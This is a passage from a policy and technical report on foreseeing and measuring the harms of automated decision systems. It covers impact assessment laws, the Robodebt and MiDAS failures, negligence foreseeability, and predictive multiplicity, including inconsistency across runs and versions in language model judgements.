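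The scoring has a weakness in that the department that wants to launch a system can lower the system's risk score through its own answers about precautions. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the risk score is reduced by 15%. A system that scores 55% (Level III) then drops to about 47% (Level II) and no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

In the EU, EU AI Act's *Article 27* puts the duty on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and not on its supplier. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe:

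- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific harms that those groups may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

Deployers must complete this assessment before first use, update it when any of these facts change, and notify the authority that supervises the market. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's announcement of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A draft questionnaire published with the announcement is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

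The EU's 2026 amendments kept the duty but made it easier to satisfy. A deployer may now refer to or quote from its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, accepts that this could avoid duplicate work. The groups worry that deployers will claim the privacy assessment covers everything and never carry out the other assessment properly. They say most organisations concentrate on data security in their privacy assessments, whereas automation can harm people without any misuse of their data. For example, the benefit office could store every payslip securely and still wrongly suspend a household's benefits.

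Under the Canadian directive, a high score triggers extra duties, whereas the EU's Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must add safeguards or abandon the plan. The effect of Article 27 therefore depends largely on whether the supervising authority reads what deployers submit.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, delivered its findings in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme assigned people debts they did not owe.

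By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only the total that an employer had reported, often for a whole year. If that total didn't match what the person had declared, the software sent them a request for an explanation. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the total, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as their income for that fortnight.

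Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job, claims benefits from January to June, and truthfully declares no income in each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year and assigns A$1,000 to each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software calculates that the person was entitled to only A$150 a fortnight. The false debt is A$450 × 13, or A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435.

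For July to December, the average is too low by the same amount, A$1,000. But the person claimed nothing in those months, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt.

Before Robodebt, officials used the same mismatches only as a reason to review a file. They reviewed about 20,000 a year, speaking to recipients and asking employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through its online version, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, gives a similar estimate of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts, raised against about 433,000 people.

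Many people warned the government. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The Royal Commission's overview describes these warnings and responses:

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary |
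| In 2015, pilots showed that only about 40% of people made contact | Human Services launched the full system without a proper evaluation |
| In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| Members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
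| In August 2018, an outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government announced in November that it would stop relying on them alone |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Royal Commission had referred four other people to the Commission, including the former minister Scott Morrison, and all four were cleared of corrupt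 conduct.

A hazard analysis would have quickly exposed the central flaw. The second step is to check whether the software has the information it needs, and annual totals do not show fortnightly income. The third is to check what happens if a person does not reply. Human Services was writing to people about benefits from up to five years earlier, using the addresses it had on file, so many would obviously never see the letter. When people did not reply, the software averaged their income, even though it could not tell whether they had moved house or had nothing to say in their defence.

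An impact assessment would have been less certain to help. Robodebt ran on rules written entirely by people, so it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act, including Article 27. Canada's directive would cover such a system. Its questionnaire would have shown that the scheme affected vulnerable people, replaced the work of officials and imposed large debts, all of which raise the impact score. But officials can answer every question without testing the calculation on a single casual worker's payslips. The directive also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start. Australian officials did so in 2014 and were advised that the method might not be lawful, but the scheme went ahead.

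The harm from Robodebt was foreseeable, but nobody had properly examined the practical problems. Human Services did not test the online screens with recipients or consult welfare organisations, and it deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Officials had examined the legal problem in 2014, but they left the legal advice out of the Cabinet proposal. When the Ombudsman pressed for the advice in 2017, they handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Better forecasting would not have prevented this, so several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to make concealment harder. It recommended that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet, that departments document the basis for their assumptions, and that they let independent experts examine the rules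 inside automated systems. The commission also recommended consulting front-line staff and advocacy groups, who would have known that many recipients work irregular hours.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to manage claims and detect fraud. Employers reported wages quarterly, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. According to people who later sued the state, the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven spent out of work.

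Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided whether people had lied. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

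The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. By 2017 it had found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and in 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement appears to have reduced errors without making the process safe.

The harm in Michigan was foreseeable from the system's design. A quarterly total can't show what somebody earned in a particular week, and a failure to reply doesn't show that a person meant to deceive. An analyst could have found both problems on paper by working through the case of one invented claimant who found a job and stopped checking the account. It is harder than in Australia's case to say whether anyone hid a warning, because no inquiry as thorough has established what Michigan's officials knew before the launch.

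### How well assessors foresee harm, and how often they try

The causes of the Robodebt and MiDAS disasters are easy to find in hindsight. A fair test of foresight would compare the harms that assessors wrote down before launch with the harms that followed. There is very little evidence of this kind for automated decisions about people.

The evidence from engineering is more encouraging. In their 2018 handbook on STPA, Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the same accident scenarios and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts did not know about. However, Leveson and Thomas developed and promote the method, and the comparisons involved physical machinery and its software. A benefit office has less clear boundaries than an aircraft, and its staff and claimants react to the system in more varied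 ways.

Environmental impact assessments have a longer and less favorable record. In 1991 Ralf Buckley compared predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with later monitoring results and found that the testable, numerical predictions were 44% accurate on average. Predictions were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected. These findings may not carry over to software, but they are a reason to treat a completed assessment as a set of guesses to check after launch.

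In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe the measurement of AI risk as immature and prone to error. They add that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk where there is room for discretion, which became clear in their discussions with risk and compliance staff. If the manager who promised savings from the system also fills in the risk questionnaire, a reviewer has reason to be suspicious of a score just below the next risk level.

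Figures on how often organisations carry out required assessments are patchy. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested, when the government had published fewer than 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The directive that requires these assessments does not cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people, so the gap does not measure violations. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported the same year that central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they listed, although no general law yet required them to.

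A New York City law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software has led to few published results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Outsiders can hardly measure compliance with such a rule without a public list of the systems it covers.

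### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts also consider foreseeability after harm has occurred. A person who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. Defendants are not usually liable for harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen. In the United States, foreseeability can matter in deciding whether there was a duty, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause).

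Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how specifically one describes it. In a Scottish case, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and burned him badly. In 1963 the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was a surprise. If the judges had asked whether anyone could have foreseen that particular explosion, the boy would probably have lost.

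In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers an AI agent that controls household devices and turns on a stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the chain of calculations that led the agent to do this. The injured resident would reply that a fire is a foreseeable result of letting software control a stove. Abungu sides with the resident, arguing that developers choose to use designs that perform well but are hard to understand and to give up direct control, so it would be unfair to let them escape liability because the results are unpredictable.

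Other legal scholars Abungu discusses reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law needs only modest refinement as long as the category of harm was foreseeable. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure how courts will decide, and judges could well reach opposite results in similar cases.

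Almost any harm becomes foreseeable if the category is broad enough. A category such as "software may cause injury" would cover everything, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. To avoid this, Abungu would use broad categories only to decide whether the developer owed a duty. Courts would still examine the facts of each case to decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the injury was too remote. This seems a sensible compromise, although it moves much of the argument to a later stage of the trial. The proposal also applies only to personal injuries caused by highly autonomous AI agents, and only under US law, so it would not directly help someone given a false debt by a simple formula.

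Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that humans predict each other fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and habits. People tend to assume that an AI system is similar to them, so its mistakes surprise them. The system's creators could discover many of these mistakes by testing it, but they currently have little incentive to. For example, a developer that never tests a hiring tool on applicants with career gaps can say that it did not know how the tool would treat them.

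Rane therefore wants courts to ask what each party knew or should have found out. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than a person and unsuitable for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing its analyses of the system's behaviour and having independent parties test it on realistic cases. Parties could no longer easily defend themselves by claiming ignorance. Impact assessments would also become important evidence, which could encourage organisations to do them carefully or to write down as little as possible.

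Robodebt's victims could sue for unjust enrichment, which concerns money that a defendant has no right to keep, without showing that anybody could have foreseen the harm. In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose such a claim.

### Colorado's repeal of its assessment duty

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required organisations that used high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year, run a risk management programme and take care to prevent discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before these requirements took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes the change as a move from substantive obligations to transparency.

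The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision in areas such as employment, lending, health care and public benefits. Developers must tell their customers about the technology's intended uses and known limitations. An organisation that uses it must notify the person affected beforehand and, if the result is unfavourable, explain the decision and the technology's role within 30 days. That person may then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have someone reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

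Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, organisations will usually have 60 days to fix a correctable violation before enforcement begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that certain uses for fraud prevention do not count as consequential decisions. The law might therefore not cover a system like MiDAS, depending on how the exception is interpreted.

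Critics of the 2024 law said that it was unworkable, would hold back innovation and would burden small companies most. Polis had already complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. President Trump has argued that state rules against algorithmic discrimination weaken American competitiveness and force developers to take race and sex into account. A practical argument for the new approach is that applicants can use an explanation and a right to reconsideration, but gain nothing directly from an assessment in a company's files.

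The main argument for keeping the assessments is that an explanation arrives after the harm, and only helps people who read it, understand it and have the energy to respond. Individual complaints may also fail to reveal a pattern. A rejected applicant can't see that the same software has rejected most other applicants with a disability, but an annual assessment could reveal this. EDRi and its partners also object to the EU's delays because companies learn that lobbying can work better than preparing to comply when lawmakers weaken safeguards before they take effect. This objection applies equally to Colorado.

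Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody knows what its assessments would have cost or whether they would have prevented any harm. The new law's notices may not reach the people they are meant for. In Michigan, many people whom MiDAS accused never saw its questionnaires, which went to accounts they didn't use, and an explanation sent to the same accounts would not have reached them either.

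## Measuring how much a decision depends on arbitrary modelling choices

Working through an invented claimant's case on paper would have exposed the flaws in Robodebt and MiDAS, but it can miss a problem with models trained on past cases. An applicant's result may depend on choices the developers made for no particular reason, such as which old files to train on, how to fill in a missing income figure, and what settings to use. Training usually also involves random numbers, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Different choices produce different models, several of which may be about equally accurate overall but give the same person different results. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

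In the housing-benefit office, an applicant who scores 72 and faces an investigation might have scored 66 if the model had been trained with a different random seed. The office would have no evidence that the first model was better. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

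### Counting the people whose result changes

The office or its supplier can test for predictive multiplicity before launch, using the files it already has:

1. Take the model that the office intends to use, called the baseline, and record its result for every person in a test group.
2. Train many rival models, each with a different sample of the old files, a different seed or different settings.
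3. Keep the rivals that are about as accurate as the best model on files that none of them was trained on.
4. Compare each remaining rival with the baseline, person by person, and count the people whose result changes.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures for the last step. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result changes under at least one rival. Discrepancy is the largest share whose result changes under any single rival. With h₀ for the baseline, h for a rival, xᵢ for person i's details and n for the number of people, they are:

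ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they match. The tester may use a different rival for each person when measuring ambiguity, but must use the same rival for everyone when measuring discrepancy.

Suppose the office tests 1,000 applicants and keeps three rivals:

| | Applicants whose result changes |
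|---|---|
| Rival A | 40 |
| Rival B | 60 |
| Rival C | 50 |
| At least one rival | 110 |

The three counts add up to 150, but 40 people are counted twice, so they cover 110 people. Ambiguity is therefore 11% and discrepancy is 6%. If the office switched to rival B, 60 people would get a different result. Another 50 would keep their result under B but get a different one under A or C.

Ambiguity never falls as the office adds rival models, so the figure means little unless the office also reports how many models it trained and what it varied. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) found that when predicting people's incomes, changing only the method of filling in missing values could move the affected share from 14% to 24%. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), ambiguity from random factors in training reached about 50% in some tests,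 and a larger pool of equally good models did not always mean higher ambiguity.

### How far two models can disagree

When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates limit how often they can disagree. Among 1,000 applicants, two models with error rates of 20% are each wrong about 200. They disagree about 400 people, or 40%, if they are never wrong about the same person, and about no one if they are wrong about the same 200. Marx and colleagues prove the general rule that discrepancy cannot exceed the tolerance (the extra error that the tester allows a competing model) plus twice the baseline's error rate. Greater accuracy therefore lowers the limit, and two models with error rates of 5% can disagree on at most 10% of cases.

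Ambiguity has no such limit. If five models are each wrong about a different fifth of the applicants, each model has an error rate of 20%, but every applicant gets a different result from one model than from the other four.

Marx and colleagues also measured multiplicity in eight sets of American criminal justice data. For each person, they searched for the most accurate simple scoring model that would reverse that person's result, and checked whether its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% for predictions of rearrest. For predictions of rearrest for violent crime, the results of 73% of Black people depended on the choice of model, compared with 37% of white people.

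They then fitted 1,100 models to the rearrest data with different settings, a method closer to the four steps above. This found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, because it missed many of the rival models that the search had found. If an office retrains its model and finds a lot of disagreement, that is important evidence, but finding little doesn't rule out disagreement among other equally good models.

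### Evidence from prisons and hospitals

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested for multiplicity in Catalonia's prisons, where staff have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The researchers had data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, including whether each person returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. They trained new scoring models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Their main pool contained 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

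They also worked out how bad the disagreement could be in theory. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Average agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people, which gives the bound:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For two models with error rates of 20%, μ and δ are both 0.4, and the bound is 60% agreement, as before. For 78 models with an average error rate of 35%, roughly that of the study's basic scoring models on the 2019 releases, the bound is about 54%.

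The observed agreement, meaning how often two models picked at random from the pool gave the same answer about a randomly chosen person, was 91%. The models weighted the same facts quite differently, but they mostly made mistakes about the same people. Nearly all the disagreement was about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements increased agreement by excluding models that were much less even-handed between groups or that lowered a score for an unfavourable fact.

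Arbitrariness was therefore much milder than in the worst case, but it was not rare. About 70% of people got the same result from all 78 models. Whichever model the prison service chose, the other 30% would have had a different result under at least one other. This 30% is closer to the 44% that Marx and colleagues found than one would expect from the 91% agreement, and a wider search might have found a higher share.

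The share of cases with conflicting results varied much more for medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of images, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of data and model type, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The 50 models gave conflicting results for 1.2% of cases in the most stable combination and for half of cases in the least stable.

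These figures depend on what counts as "equally accurate". Lockfisch and colleagues counted a model as equally accurate if the test data could not show a real difference between it and the best of its group of 50, rather than allowing a fixed extra error of one point. The breast ultrasound test had only 156 images. With one type of model, the best version got 9.6% of them wrong, and the test could not clearly distinguish it from versions with error rates up to about 22%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that really are worse. A hospital with such a small test set may need more images before it can decide which models to keep.

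More capable models can make decisions more stable, but only if they are more accurate. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of one model type on the ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 85% to 89%, and the share of stable cases rose by about 13 percentage points. On the X-rays, accuracy and stability hardly changed.

### Language models that change their answers

Unlike a scoring formula's output, a language model's output is usually partly random, so an office that submits the same file twice may get two different decisions. Changes in wording that are irrelevant to the case can also change the decision, as can the supplier's updates to the model.

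Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured the effect of simply running a model again. They had four models score 572 CVs seven times each, with identical instructions. Two were language models from OpenAI. The other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. The researchers marked each CV as a fit or not, and also drew up a shortlist of the top five in each pool of 41 to 65 candidates:

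| Model | Fit-or-not labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Usual top-five candidates missing from a run's shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

The shortlists changed far more than the labels, because a small change in score can push someone off a five-person shortlist and the language models often gave tied scores near the cut-off. An employer that tested only the labels would think GPT-6.1 Sol was very stable, even though nearly one in five of the model's usual top candidates missed the shortlist in a typical run.

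This instability can also hide discrimination. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a demographic detail to the CVs, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped between 4% and 15% of the original top five, no more than when the CVs were unchanged. A tester who ran each version once could not distinguish the effect of the added detail from the model's variation between runs. A stable model can still respond to irrelevant details. Laya always gave identical CVs the same score, but adding a name to a top-five candidate's CV pushed the candidate off the shortlist about one time in five.

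#### Rewording

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied wording more directly, using 1,000 complaints about financial companies from a US government database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, such as those of a younger person or a college graduate, with instructions to keep every fact. Two older OpenAI models and JEV then decided whether the customer should receive money.

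Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Across all 36 versions, between 10% and 23% of complaints had at least one version with a different outcome. As in the Catalan study, comparing pairs gives a much smaller figure than counting everyone who could be affected. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the average gaps between social groups were less than half a percentage point, and an audit that looked only at group averages would have missed the changes.

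Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites. One judged that 3% changed a fact that might matter, and the other judged that 12% did. Leaving out the rewrites that either model had flagged, or whose dollar amounts differed, reduced the disagreement only slightly, so changed facts probably explain little of it.

Even describing the same odds as a gain or a loss can change a model's recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes tests of seven language models on 240 scenarios in health, finance, education and law. A patient, for example, might describe an operation as having a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. When the questions were worded conversationally, switching between the gain and loss descriptions changed the recommendation substantially more often than repeating the same question did.

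#### New versions

Updating a model can change its decisions much more than rerunning the old version. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review research papers submitted to a conference. The share of papers rated as worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released seven months apart. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points. Rerunning the same version changed whether a paper was rated as worth accepting for at most five papers.

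After a model update, an office can move its threshold so that the new model approves as many people as the old one, but this may not correct for changes in who is approved. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), an update to one model that scored research proposals changed 59% of the selection in the top 30%. Adjusting the scores corrected the average but reversed almost none of the changes to individual proposals. The direction of change is also hard to predict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), some updates made essay grading stricter and others made it more lenient, even within one family of models.

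The effects found with papers and essays may differ in size for benefit claims, but a benefit office can run the same test. It can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed, save a set of old files, and run every proposed new version on them before switching. With the old version as the baseline and the new one as a rival, the office then counts the people whose result changes.

Verdicts still vary between runs when the model version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 5% of one version's verdicts changed when the test was repeated, against 15% for a neighbouring version of the same model. The office therefore has to rerun the model on each file, usually more than once. If a model flags a file in a share p of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a file flagged in nine runs out of ten, that is 18%, so a single repeat will probably miss the variation.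 Ten runs have a 65% chance of including both answers.

### Averages, favourable scores and their costs

Suppose the office has trained five equally accurate models, and they give one applicant scores of 66, 69, 71, 72 and 74. The threshold for an investigation is 70. The office could use the average, use the score that is best for the applicant, or ask a person to decide.

The average is 70.4, so the office would investigate. Averaging makes scores more stable because the models' arbitrary differences partly cancel out. But some people will still be close to the threshold, and another five models might give this applicant an average of 69.8. Priest found that averaging JEV's probabilities over six orders of the answer options reduced disagreement about money only from 3.3% to 3.2%. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority decision reduced it from 4.1% to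 3.6% for one of the OpenAI models, too small a change to rule out chance. It also required three rewrites and three decisions for every complaint. Another drawback of averaging, which Singh and Castillo point out, is that staff find it harder to explain a score from many formulas than one from a single list of points.

The most favourable score is 66, so the office would leave the applicant alone. Singh and Castillo recommend this for prisoners, on the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Their error rates imply roughly these numbers for the 1,881 people released in 2019:

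| | RisCanvi as now used | One new scoring model | Lowest score from 78 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly predicted to return to prison | 70 | 570 | 370 |
| People who returned but were predicted not to | 460 | 90 | 170 |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-score rule would wrongly predict a return to prison for about 200 fewer people, but miss about 80 more who did return. It also had the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who returned and for people who did not) of the methods compared. But part of its success may come from the training data. For releases after 2014, the data included only people who had returned to prison, so the models probably predicted too many returns, and a rule that lowers every score would correct for that. The rule is also lenient only compared with the new models. A prison service that replaced RisCanvi with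 it would wrongly predict a return for about 300 more people, but miss far fewer who do return.

The rule becomes more lenient as models are added to the pool, because an extra model can improve a person's best score but never worsen it. The office should therefore fix the number of models in advance. The rule also works poorly when places are limited. If an employer gives every job applicant their highest score but can shortlist only five, some applicants lose their places because others move up.

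### Passing uncertain cases to people

In the example, two of the five models would leave the applicant alone and three would not. If the office requires all five to agree, the system abstains, meaning that it makes no decision and a member of staff looks at the file. The staff time this requires is easy to forecast, because, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes, an office that abstains whenever any rival model disagrees will abstain at a rate equal to the ambiguity. In the earlier example, that is 110 files out of 1,000, or 110 hours of work if each file takes an hour. With the 44% ambiguity found in the COMPAS data, staff would have to decide nearly half the cases.

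Lockfisch and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with groups of two, five and ten models. Larger groups left more cases undecided, but their decisions were usually more accurate and more consistent. The rule has a serious weakness because it misses errors that all the models share. This was clearest in the X-rays, where every model made the same mistake on some images, so those images weren't referred to a doctor. Agreement between models is evidence that a result doesn't depend on the seed, but it is only weak evidence that the result is right.

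A simpler rule, which needs only one model, is to refer everyone close to the threshold, for example all scores from 66 to 74. There is some support for this. Disagreement in the Catalan study was concentrated near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model judged the same answers five times, and every verdict that changed came from a case with an average probability between 40% and 60%. The office should still check the rule against its own models, since a rival model may disagree strongly about someone whose score is far from the threshold.

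Conformal prediction gives the office a more systematic way to choose whom to refer. The office starts with, for example, 999 past cases whose true answers are known and which the model was not trained on. For each case, it records the probability the model gave to the true answer. It then finds the cut-off that 900 of the 999 cases reach, say 30%. For a new application, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives "correct" 85% and "contains an error" 15%, only the first answer remains and the system can decide. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, both remain and the office refers the file.

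If new cases come from the same population as the old ones, the answers that remain will include the true one at least 90% of the time on average. The automatic decisions can still be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose the system refers 400 of 1,000 files because both answers remain. The true answer is always one of the two, so the guarantee allows up to 100 mistakes among the other 600 files, an error rate of 17%. The guarantee may also fail for a smaller group even if it holds overall, and it can fail entirely under distribution shift. It applies to a single model, so another model with the same guarantee may refer different people.

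The office could also train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong, and refer the files with the highest predicted risk of error. This might catch mistakes unrelated to the threshold. But the second model needs examples of past mistakes, including people the first model should have flagged but didn't, so investigators would have to check a random sample of unflagged files. Any fault in the labels would also affect the second model's predictions, and it may stop working after the first model is updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which includes tests on programming problems, found no warning sign that reliably identified the cases a new version of a language model would get wrong.

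All these rules assume that a person will handle the uncertain cases better, or at least more acceptably, than the model. They may also send people from some groups for review more often. Priest found no such difference between writing styles when referring the most uncertain 20% of complaints, but the test could not rule one out.

### Whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects people because of a meaningless detail in their CVs may be foolish, but has no general duty to choose well, and the applicants can try elsewhere. The paper holds that arbitrariness matters morally when the person has a separate right to a decision based on good reasons, or when it shuts the same people out of many opportunities, as could happen if many employers used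 the same model.

Others think that even a single decision needs better justification. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises an argument by Emily Black and colleagues, who write of a "crisis of justifiability". If a bank's model refuses a loan and an equally accurate model would have approved it, the applicant has grounds to question whether the refusal was fair or objective. The bank can explain how its model reached the score, but not why it used that model. Marx and colleagues add that people whose results depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

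The two sides are closer on public benefits than on jobs and private loans. Creel and Hellman's exception covers anyone with a right to a reasoned decision, and the law gives eligible people a claim to housing benefit. Lockfisch and colleagues argue similarly that patients can expect consistent, evidence-based treatment and cannot meaningfully consent to a diagnosis that depends on a random seed. Nobody has a right to a particular job or loan, but the bank could still be criticised for presenting an arbitrary result as a finding about the applicant.

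It is sometimes better to keep the variation than to remove it. Ganesh and colleagues describe a proposal by Gur-Arieh and Lee to prefer consistency when one organisation decides or the question is factual, and diversity when many organisations decide or the question involves values. On this view, a benefit office that checks incomes should give the same answer every time, but ten banks should not all use the same arbitrary model.

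A common reply to these worries is that human decisions vary too. Guo reports that across 36,464 papers submitted to the same conference, the correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human did, although the difference might be due to chance. Someone who objects to a model because another model would have decided differently should presumably object to these reviewers too.

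The reply is a good argument against holding models to a standard that no official meets. It is weaker as a defence of any particular system. Judging research leaves more room for opinion than checking a payslip, so officials who apply detailed rules may agree far more often than reviewers do. An update to a model can also make every decision harsher overnight, which no single reviewer could do. And when a person appeals, the office can ask another official to look at the case afresh, while a fixed formula will return the same score. (Whether arbitrary differences between models carry through to the final decision when people make it is a separate question, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) takes up with an experiment in college admissions.)

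To compare its staff with the models, the office could give 100 files to two investigators who work separately, and count how often they disagree. If they disagree about 12 files, and two rival models disagree about 6 of the same 100, the models are more consistent than the staff, though not necessarily more accurate. Comparing those 12 files with the models' ambiguity would be misleading, because ambiguity depends on how many models are compared. In the Catalan study, two models disagreed about 9% of people on average, but 78 models disagreed about 30%. Likewise, 78 investigators would probably disagree about many more files than two investigators would.

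## Trying the system on real cases before full use

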